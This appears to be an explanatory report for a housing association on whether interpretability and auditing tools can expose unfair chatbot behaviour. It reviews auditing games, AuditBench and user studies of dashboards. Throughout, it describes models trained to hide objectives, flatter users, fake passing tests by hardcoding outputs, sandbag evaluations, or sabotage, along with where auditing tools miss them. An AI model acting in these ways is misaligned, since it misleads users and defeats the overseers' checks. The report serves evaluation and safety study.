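In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game with human players. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, and to conceal that objective. A reward model is a program that scores outputs in place of human raters during training. It makes mistakes that a language model can exploit, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate where it doesn't belong.

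*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), another study of auditing games, recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. All the participants were AI researchers. The successful teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active led teams to the objective. Searching the training data and prompting the model in unusual ways also helped.

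This result is encouraging for tools that read internals, but only four teams took part, and it is unclear how much of the success came from access to the training data. If the association had the weights but not the training data, its access would differ from that of both the teams that succeeded and those that failed. In a later game run by the UK AI Security Institute, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

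People can play each game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore used AI agents as the investigators. These are language models that choose their own next step and can use tools. An agent starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat a game with different tools and compare the results.

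### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models by training Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One target always flatters the user. Others invent citations, favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or agree with users who are wrong. The behaviour closest to the board's worry is "contextual optimism", in which the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

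Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. To plant the behaviour, the team trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the assistant had shown it. To teach the models to hide it, the team used a lighter training, with example answers in which the assistant didn't admit to the behaviour, and a stronger one that also penalised admissions.

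The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and another model decided whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The team ran every combination of target and set-up 16 times, for 896 runs per set-up.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success |
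|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three other ways of prompting the target | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many prompts at once | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder features, or the logit lens | Little benefit on any type of target |
| Activation oracles, or steering towards confession | Better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours |

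The best tool was black-box and found the behaviour in about 520 of its 896 runs, compared with about 318 for chat alone. The three prompting techniques did not help until a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers together. For the association, this is a reason to try many different test messages before examining a model's internals.

Honesty steering did harm because the steered targets often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator noticed the difference between the steered and unsteered replies and followed false leads. Staff who steer a chatbot on Neuronpedia could easily make the same mistake, since the steering itself may produce a reply that sounds like a confession.

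The averages hide large differences between the four types of target:

| Target learned from | Concealment training | Tools that read or change internals | Best tool overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | 46.9% on average, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Lighter | About 34%, the same as chat alone | A modest gain |
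| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat alone | Almost no gain |

On the hardest targets, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. The best tool has the target continue ordinary text instead of answering as an assistant, which suits models trained on documents. Half the targets were trained this way, which raises the tool's average. A supplier adapting a chatbot to housing enquiries would more likely train it on example conversations, so the last two rows are probably the better guide for the association.

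These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The team found that about 11% of the examples in the stronger concealment training were faulty and had taught some targets to make up the user's next message. It fixed the data, retrained those models and reran all the experiments, so figures from earlier versions may differ.

### One case where features helped

Some target models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version that learned this behaviour from documents and had the lighter concealment training, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoder features. The features' labels referred to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

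The association would hope to use its residence-status feature in the same way. But activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs on the same target, and two of the black-box tools did so in 15. The team also picked this case as an illustration, and among the 672 such comparisons (56 targets with 12 tools each), a few would show a jump from one to eight by chance.

In the team's other example, no tool that reads internals helped. Chat alone rarely revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. A black-box tool that had the target write users' messages produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because the training examples had been full of them. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The same tool might expose a chatbot trained to treat visa holders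 differently, by producing an unusual number of imaginary tenants with visas.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Before running the full games, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool separately by putting its output into a single prompt and asking a model to guess the behaviour. A second model, which knew the answer, also judged whether the output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests made little difference to the investigator. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and offers three explanations.

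Investigators often don't use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never used it. With that tool, it found only about 15% of the behaviours that the helper-assisted version revealed reliably. When it did use a tool, it often chose inputs that led the target to produce the same output it would have produced anyway.

A tool can also draw investigators away from a method that was working. Investigators who read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which hardly ever came up otherwise. The summaries raised success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on targets that defer to mistaken users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on targets that withhold information to protect animals.

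Evidence is easier to recognise when you already know the answer. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected test results and presenting it as a solution. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is plainly relevant once you know about the cheating. The investigator didn't know, and asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The association's staff would be in the same position with a feature labelled "visa and residence status", which could point to curt replies, wrong advice about tenancy rights, or nothing at all.

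These failures might be less common with a more capable investigator, and the team expects the gap to narrow as agents improve. The team also had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles in several stages before the agent could use it. Staff looking at an unfiltered feature list would have more to sort through.

AuditBench barely measures false alarms. Every target has a hidden behaviour, the investigator knows this, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. The board, however, doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But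 five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

### Planted bias in medical models

The planted behaviours most like unfair treatment of tenants come from medicine. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to take shortcuts based on who the patient was. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, others to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and others to recommend low doses for Asian patients. "Model organism" is the usual name for a model with a planted behaviour, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

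An AI auditor, Gemma 4 31B, investigated 163 of these models. It began with ten biased answers from each model and then had 15 turns to ask questions. It could use two turns to view output from one of three internal tools: sparse autoencoder features, the Jacobian lens or honesty steering. Another model scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The auditor did best on racial bias, then gender, then age. All three tools improved on questioning alone for the racial bias, but honesty steering made the result worse for the age bias. So a tool's value depended on the bias, which an auditor doesn't know in advance. Questioning alone worked best on the models whose step-by-step reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Asking a chatbot to reason aloud is therefore worth trying before inspecting its internals, although this check would miss a bias that never appears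 in the reasoning.

The result on racial bias is the most favourable for the association, because the tools helped with the kind of behaviour that worries the board. But the auditor started from ten answers that showed the bias, and the association would first have to find such answers.

### How much depends on the planting

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by taking a finished model and training it further on a narrow set of examples. A behaviour planted this way may leave much clearer traces than one the model learned during ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same behaviours in different ways. They gave small models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

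The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how well the tools worked on them would then come from how the models acquired the quirk, not how strong it was. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% for models that had the quirk mixed into one stage of their original training, which is more realistic, and 16.3% for models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results.

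The strongest results generally came from comparing a model with the version from before the quirk was planted. If the same text gives an activation of (2, 1) in the original and (2, 3) in the altered model, the difference is (0, 2), and the investigator can apply a lens or an oracle to that difference. Many commercial models have no suitable original. An association whose supplier has fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B has one, because Google publishes it. A specialist could subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and look for what the supplier's training had added. This wouldn't reveal a bias that was already in Google's version, since it would cancel out.

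Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, and a tool might then look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues found that some widely used test models had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. Across 19 models with the quirks about cakes, food and submarines, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). There is no simple correction, because the relationship varies. In the medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias when the model had kept its medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias when the model had kept its conversational ability.

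In these experiments, a tool can get credit for finding something that ordinary questions would have revealed. *Pando* (2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. It plants an exact decision rule in a model, controls whether the model explains its decisions, and limits the number of questions. It then measures how well an investigator can predict new decisions, so a plausible explanation of the model counts only if it improves the predictions.

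### Behaviour that nobody planted

One way to avoid these problems is to study behaviour that a model already has. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using Gemma 3 27B, the same model as the association's. They tested the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries (with Neuronpedia's labels), an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder. The team includes developers of the last two, so it had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

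The CHIVE method begins with prompts taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and an investigating model looks for surprising behaviour in the answers. The investigating model then edits the prompt, collects another 30 answers and counts how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Gemma had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

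Each edit provides a question with a known answer, namely whether the edit would alter the behaviour. The team counted an edit as making a difference if the rate of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if it moved by 15 or less. This produced 1,294 questions for Gemma. A second AI model, the predictor, read the conversation and the proposed edit and estimated the probability of a change. In some runs it could also use one of the three tools up to five times.

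Each score below is the chance that the predictor assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
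| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and when the predictor could use the tools more often. The team also had another model search overnight for better instructions and settings for each tool, but it found none. Barez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that current tools don't clearly help AI investigators, and describe changing that as an open problem.

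In AuditBench, activation oracles did better than sparse autoencoders, but that difference disappears here. For Opus, the three tools score within 0.004 of one another, and all score slightly below having no tool. These predictors were also far more capable than the small investigator in AuditBench, so a weak investigator can't fully explain the tools' poor results.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they put something out of place into the activations. If a model is concealing a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the conversation, where the predictor can read it, but the predictor still needs the link between that cause and the behaviour. The natural language autoencoder descriptions that the predictor chose to read included this link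 for only three of 479 edits that mattered.

The tools did change the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. In one example, Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that can't generate text. The descriptions of its activations didn't mention the distinction between models that can generate text and those that can't, so the predictor correctly concluded that a reminder about what chatbots do would not change the recommendation. In another example, Gemma looked up the channel of a streamer called xqc, whom the user had never mentioned. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor attributed this to Gemma's general knowledge. In fact, Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour.

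Opus was more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter when it had the natural language autoencoder. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. For the association, missing an edit that matters is the worse error, because it means dismissing a real cause.

The team also checked the usual defence of these tools, which is that they suggest explanations worth testing. They used the published cases for natural language autoencoders, including one in which Claude answered English messages in Russian. Given only a description of that behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Anyone with a puzzling chatbot reply could, at almost no cost, ask a capable model for likely causes before using these tools. This works only once somebody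 has noticed the behaviour. The study didn't test whether a tool could find oddities by scanning thousands of replies.

The study also excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. It covered only behaviours whose cause investigators can isolate by editing the prompt. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for example in judging whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those cases, but it is not conclusive.

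Staff who ask a chatbot why it gave a certain reply may not get an accurate answer. In the same study, the researchers put a hint in a question and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time, whether or not that was true. It did much better after training on tens of thousands of examples, but a chatbot from a supplier is unlikely to have had that training.

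The association can run the edits directly, and a full CHIVE investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model. With 30 replies to each version of a message, though, a difference of up to about 25 percentage points could be chance if the behaviour occurs around half the time. Thirty replies are enough to identify a misleading word like "max", but staff would need about 1,600 replies to each version to reliably detect a five-point difference between Polish and British tenants.

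## Studies of people without machine-learning training

The investigators in the auditing games were AI researchers or language models. The housing association's staff have read hundreds of complaints and can recognise a curt reply, but most have never designed an experiment. Very few researchers have tested whether people like them can use tools that read a model's internals. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces for inspecting or changing internals and classes only three as being for lay users.

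Developers often test such tools on people much like themselves. *ConceptViz* (2025), a system for exploring sparse autoencoder features, was tested on 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models. The 16 students in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had no specialist knowledge of interpretability, but they only rated how interpretable the features of image models were.

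Beginners may also be slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants each studied two features of an image model. They looked at five example images per feature, named the concept, and then estimated how strongly the feature would respond to other images. This took 25 minutes on average, even with simplified scoring. Text features may be quicker to study, but a first attempt at the feature-page check described earlier will probably take longer than ten minutes.

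### Philosophy students with a logit lens

The most detailed evidence about beginners comes from the development of PatchLens, the website where users drag an activation from one prompt to another. Before designing it, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research. The students followed a tutorial that required some Python, used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, and then tried to answer a question of their own.

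Ten students finished, and nine found something potentially interesting. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in a model's intermediate layers. The student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers before the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The stereotype seemed to be present inside the model but didn't appear in its answer, which is close to what worries the association's board.

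The student didn't know what to conclude from this, and one prompt isn't much evidence. "Steward" could be the start of "stewardess" or just another job on an aircraft. Reversing the pairs ("woman: man, queen: king, actress: actor, pilot:") would help distinguish these explanations. If "steward" ranked just as highly, its rank would probably have little to do with gender. The student would then have to repeat the comparison with other occupations.

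Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the main barrier was designing an experiment, not understanding the technique. Students could ask a question and write a single prompt fairly easily, but struggled to design a set of prompts that would support a general conclusion. One student generated more variations than they had time to read. Another tried to study rhyme, but had to rewrite the first prompt because the model continued it with a common word that didn't rhyme.

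The students also found it hard to judge how far to believe the results. Several gave no opinion of the technique, or said they trusted it because of their conversations with the people running the workshop. An association that hires a consultant to demonstrate one of these tools could easily come to trust it for the same reason. The students who had been most confident at the start that they could explain how models produce text became less confident. The researchers see this as a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations.

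Ten philosophy students from a later group spent two hours with the first version of PatchLens. Nine completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, on which 68 is the benchmark for acceptable usability. The average was 51.9, with scores from 32.5 to 75. The students couldn't navigate the site without help, and several had forgotten the difference between the logit lens and patching. Nine people are too few for a precise score, so the team used their comments mainly to find problems. It added explanations and a guided tour before testing the site again.

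### A trial with 61 people

For the main trial, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive website that uses the small model GPT-2 to teach the structure of a language model. The median age was 38, and most used AI tools several times a week. After a guided session, the participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models work.

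| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned difficulty operating the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

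The result on knowledge is inconclusive. The PatchLens group scored 1.22 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher, which makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. The trial could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 points or more. One question used the word "weights" in all its answers, a term that Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Leaving that question out reduces the gap to 0.91 points.

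The difference in prompts is much clearer, though it partly reflects the design of the two sites. PatchLens shows nothing until the user enters a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a working example, and nine of its users ran no prompts. The PatchLens tutorial also supplied 18 prompts to imitate. One of them, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", shows that the model has no information about the user except what is in the prompt. Participants wrote their own versions about pets and their mother's name.

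That habit could be useful to an association. Its staff probably can't design a good experiment from scratch, but a specialist could write a template, such as two messages that differ in one detail and end with the same yes-or-no question. Staff could then fill it in with the countries, repairs and complaints they know from their work.

The groups clearly differed on only one measure of the participants' experience, mental demand. Neither site reached the usability benchmark, and PatchLens scored 59.1. PatchLens users rated their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of the nine learning objectives, compared with one for the other group. These comparisons are rough because most objectives had only one question.

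Immediately after one session, the trial tested what participants knew about how models produce text. None of them had to find a fault in a chatbot, so the results can't show whether they would have found one.

### When a patch changes nothing

Suppose the association's staff copy the state at "boiler" from the message about Poland into the message about Leeds, and the model's answer to "Is this repair urgent?" stays the same. There are several possible explanations:

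- The model doesn't use the tenant's nationality to answer this question.
- It does use it, but the information is at another layer or position, or in several places at once.
- The prompts are unsuitable. If a prompt ends with a complete sentence, for example, the next token may be punctuation whatever the user patches.
- The software failed, or the user didn't complete the drag.

The screen looks much the same whether a patch fails or works without changing the model's answer. Researchers repeat the test in many places and can compare the results, but a beginner who has run a single patch has nothing to compare it with. In most software, an action with no visible effect means that something has gone wrong, so it is natural to blame the tool. One participant in the trial spent a long time dragging and dropping and said, "I don't think I got it to work", though the patch may have worked without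 changing the answer.

Two students in the pilot rightly lost confidence in PatchLens after prompts that ended with a space produced misleading output. The team fixed the bug that caused this.

The PatchLens tutorial deals with the problem by using only pre-checked prompts, so that a beginner's first patch visibly changes the answer. Before each experiment of their own, staff could similarly repeat the patch that changes "Rome" to "Paris". They could then take two messages that name different countries and end with "The country I moved from is", and patch the country's name at an early layer. If the answer changes both times, the software works and the staff are using it correctly.

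An unchanged answer about urgency would then be evidence about the effect of nationality, but only at the one layer and position patched. In a model with 62 layers, a 20-token message has 1,240 places to patch, and PatchLens allows one at a time. Staff who know that the tool works may take one unchanged answer as proof that nationality has no effect, which would be a worse mistake than thinking the tool was broken.

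### Dashboards beside the chat

A dashboard is easier to use, because its developers have already chosen what to measure. Chen, Wu and colleagues built an early example, TalkTuner, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It uses probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The estimates appear beside the conversation and update as it continues. Users can also override an estimate, for example by setting gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again.

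One of the team's own tests resembles the unfair treatment that the board fears. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its internal estimate of the user to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights. Someone who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that other users got a different one.

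Nineteen people tried the TalkTuner dashboard. Chen and colleagues report that participants liked seeing the internal estimates, which helped them expose biased behaviour and feel more in control. But 16 of the 19 were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates. The probes were 94–98% accurate on conversations that language models had written while playing users of a given age, gender, education or status. Real tenants are likely to be less stereotypical and harder to classify. TalkTuner also did not estimate nationality.

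Researchers at the MIT Media Lab later built a dashboard that describes the chatbot instead of the user (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025, *Neural Transparency*). In the first of two studies, they asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and to predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). About half then saw a circular chart of these traits, calculated from the activations of a small Llama model. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise their instructions at any time.

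People's predictions differed from the calculated scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Their predictions still rose and fell with the scores (the correlation for empathy was 0.68), so they were mostly misjudging the amount of each trait rather than simply guessing.

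Participants liked the chart, rating it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again, but it made no measurable difference to what they did. People who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't. The two groups ended up with similar chatbots and were equally confident about predicting unintended behaviour. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since most sensible instructions produce an acceptable support chatbot. Even so, if an association's staff like a dashboard in a supplier's demonstration, that doesn't show it will improve their decisions.

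### Calculating a trait score

The claim that people misjudged 11 traits depends on the scores being accurate. To test the scores, the researchers had a language model write instructions that called for different levels of each trait, and measured how closely the scores followed those levels. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the scores that a straight line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. It was 0.73 to 0.90 for five of the eight pairs of opposite traits, but about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Some of the apparent misjudgements may therefore be errors in the scores.

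The scores did better in the second study, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, which used a larger Llama model and six pairs of traits. To find a direction for empathy, the team had the model answer 40 questions under instructions to be empathetic and again under instructions to be cold. The direction is the difference in means between the two sets of answers. Before each reply, the software takes the activation $a$ at the last token of the user's message and compares it with that direction, $v$:

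$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the usual measurement of an activation against a direction, and the bottom is the sum of the squared entries of $v$. For example, suppose the average activation is (3, 2) for empathetic answers and (1, 0) for cold ones. The direction $v$ is the difference between them, (2, 2), so the bottom of the fraction is 4 + 4 = 8. For a new activation of (3, −1), the top is 6 − 2 = 4 and the score is 4 / 8 = 0.5. This means the activation extends half as far along $v$ as the distance between the two averages.

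The software then divides a positive score by the highest score from a set of simulated conversations. If the highest score were 2, the chart would show a chatbot that scored 0.5 as 25% empathetic. The software divides a negative score by the lowest score from the set and labels the result "unempathetic".

For the validation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten sets of instructions for each trait at each level from 1 to 10. This time $R^2$ was at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people, including a study author, also rated a sample of 60 instructions. Their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average.

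These are good results, but they show only that a score rises when the instructions call for more of a trait. They don't show that zero is the right boundary between empathetic and unempathetic, and the formula doesn't subtract a neutral baseline. In the example above, the average cold answer, (1, 0), scores 2 / 8 = 0.25, so the chart would label it slightly empathetic. Adding the same amount to every score leaves $R^2$ unchanged, so the validation couldn't reveal this kind of error. In addition, the human raters judged the instructions rather than the chatbot's replies.

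The chart may also respond much less to some traits than to others. In simulations with an ordinary assistant, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, whereas messages meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The messages may not have made the assistant much more sycophantic, or the score may have failed to detect the change.

### A live display during a conversation

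In the second study, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot willing to play any character. No one saw a chart during the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no chart, 85 to a fixed chart calculated from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 to a live chart. The live chart updated after every message, kept a history of each trait and flagged the largest change.

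Participants rated the six traits before and after each conversation. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and measured each person's error as

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - s_t)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the person's rating of trait $t$ and $s_t$ is the calculated score. Someone who was wrong by 0.5 on three traits and exactly right on the others would have an error of about 0.35.

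Without a chart, people's ratings for the first conversation differed from the scores by an average of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The difference was slightly larger after the ten-minute conversation than before it.

In the second conversation, the errors of people with either chart were 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those of people without one, and errors with the live chart were 0.32 standard deviations smaller than with the fixed one. These effects are modest. If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a chart would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the charts made no difference. The benefit was concentrated in conversations with the role-playing chatbot, which is less like a repairs assistant than the other chatbot.

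The study's biggest problem is that the chart displays the same scores that count as the correct answers. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and could not just copy one reading. That is fair, but people with the live chart could look back through each trait's history and estimate its average. The study therefore shows that ordinary people can read such a chart and use it to revise their impressions, but not that they became better at judging how the chatbot treats its users.

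One participant had the live chart but preferred to read the replies, found the chatbot very kind, and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The calculated score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38, so the study counted the rating as a serious error. Yet the researchers describe the replies as supportive on the surface. Either the chart showed something that the text concealed, or the chart was wrong. Independent ratings of the replies would have helped to settle this, but the study didn't collect any. Tenants see only the replies, so an association should have people rate those before it acts on a chart like this.

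Another participant had the fixed chart, which showed the chatbot as very slightly empathetic. After a question about retirement savings, the empathy score fell to −0.65, which the fixed chart couldn't show. The participant noticed from the replies that the chatbot had become cold and rated it accordingly. Someone else with a fixed chart relied on it and rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although the scores had been strongly on the honest side for most of the conversation. A dashboard that only describes a chatbot's starting instructions could mislead staff in the same way.

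The charts may also have limited overconfidence. People who never saw one rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end than at the start, although their accuracy had not improved. The groups that saw charts reported no significant increase. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a direct comparison of the groups' changes would be stronger evidence.

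### Is more trust a good thing?

The two MIT studies don't show that charts of a model's internals reliably raise or lower people's trust in it, although the first is sometimes cited as evidence that they raise it. In that study, participants who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards than those who didn't, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. However, they had also reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the change over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups. The final difference was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach statistical significance, and it did so narrowly. In the second study, trust rose by 0.27 points among people without a chart and did not rise among the others.

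If a chart raises users' trust, the extra trust is useful only to the extent that the chart's readings are correct. Suppose 20 of every 100 chatbots flatter their users, and a chart flags 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Then 8 of the flatterers and 72 of the others would get a clean chart, so a buyer who saw one could lower the estimated chance of flattery from 20% to 10%. If the chart flagged only 20% of the flatterers, 16 of them would get a clean chart, and the chance would still be 18%, though the buyer would see the same clean chart. Neither MIT study measured how often its charts miss a harmful trait in ordinary use, so there is no good way to tell how much extra trust a clean chart deserves.

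In the first study, any extra trust would have been hard to justify. The two groups had made similar chatbots, and the chart was least reliable on hallucination, which should matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

Older research suggests that training doesn't remove the risk. Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). The data scientists used InterpretML and SHAP, which help explain how much each input, such as a person's income, contributes to a model's prediction. They trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) could answer questions with a different tool, but they struggled with some of the concepts behind it. The researchers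 recommended a tutorial even for experienced users.

These tools are older than feature browsers and activation charts and work differently, so the figures don't apply to the newer tools. The newer tools create the same temptation, though, because their output is also tidy and doesn't show its limits. Lincroft and colleagues therefore recommend putting each warning next to the result it applies to, where people will read it, and say that PatchLens only partly does this.

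Teaching people how models work may not be enough either. Lincroft and colleagues cite one study in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and its limits did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. But in another study they cite, a two-hour workshop helped students judge a chatbot's answers.

Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could also mislead users deliberately, by quietly lowering the level of sycophancy shown on a dashboard to make its product look safer. An association that gets both its chatbot and its dashboard from one supplier should ask who sets the scale, and whether someone independent can recalculate the scores from the model's activations.

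### Staff, auditors and journalists

The participants in these studies were mostly students, researchers and people paid small amounts to take part in online experiments. None were employees deciding whether their organisation should deploy a system, and none faced consequences for being wrong. No published experiment appears to have studied compliance officers, journalists or auditors without technical training using these tools to investigate a model.

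The closest evidence from inside an organisation is older fieldwork on corporate data science teams. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) describes data scientists who couldn't explain individual decisions and instead told business colleagues how the algorithm worked in general. Few colleagues found this useful, and those who did tended to have technical backgrounds. The data scientists then stressed how valuable the results were and played down the need to understand the model. An association that asks its supplier why a tenant got a particular reply could likewise receive a general account of sparse autoencoders.

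Huang and colleagues have proposed a tool that would better suit users without machine-learning training. A recruiter would select a sentence from an AI's assessment of a candidate, such as a remark about limited leadership potential, and see which parts of the CV and which of the model's internal features contributed to it. The recruiter could then compare two CVs that differed in one detail, and swap internal features between them to see whether the assessment changed. A housing version could start from a curt sentence in a reply to a tenant. Huang and colleagues have not tested the proposal with recruiters.

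An association considering a dashboard could run its own small trial. Three staff members could separately read the same 20 conversations, first without the dashboard and a week later with it, and record which replies they would escalate to a manager. If they agreed less when using the dashboard, or escalated different replies than before but couldn't explain why from the text, the dashboard would not yet be a sound basis for decisions about tenants.

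## Commercial platforms and what their customers report

An association that can't design its own experiments could pay a company to examine a model's internals. The clearest example of such a service is Ember, which Goodfire launched in December 2024. Goodfire ran two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on its own servers, with a dictionary of features for each. Customers' programs sent in text, got back the features active on it, and could use those features to steer the model. Goodfire called Ember the first hosted service of its kind and aimed it at AI researchers.

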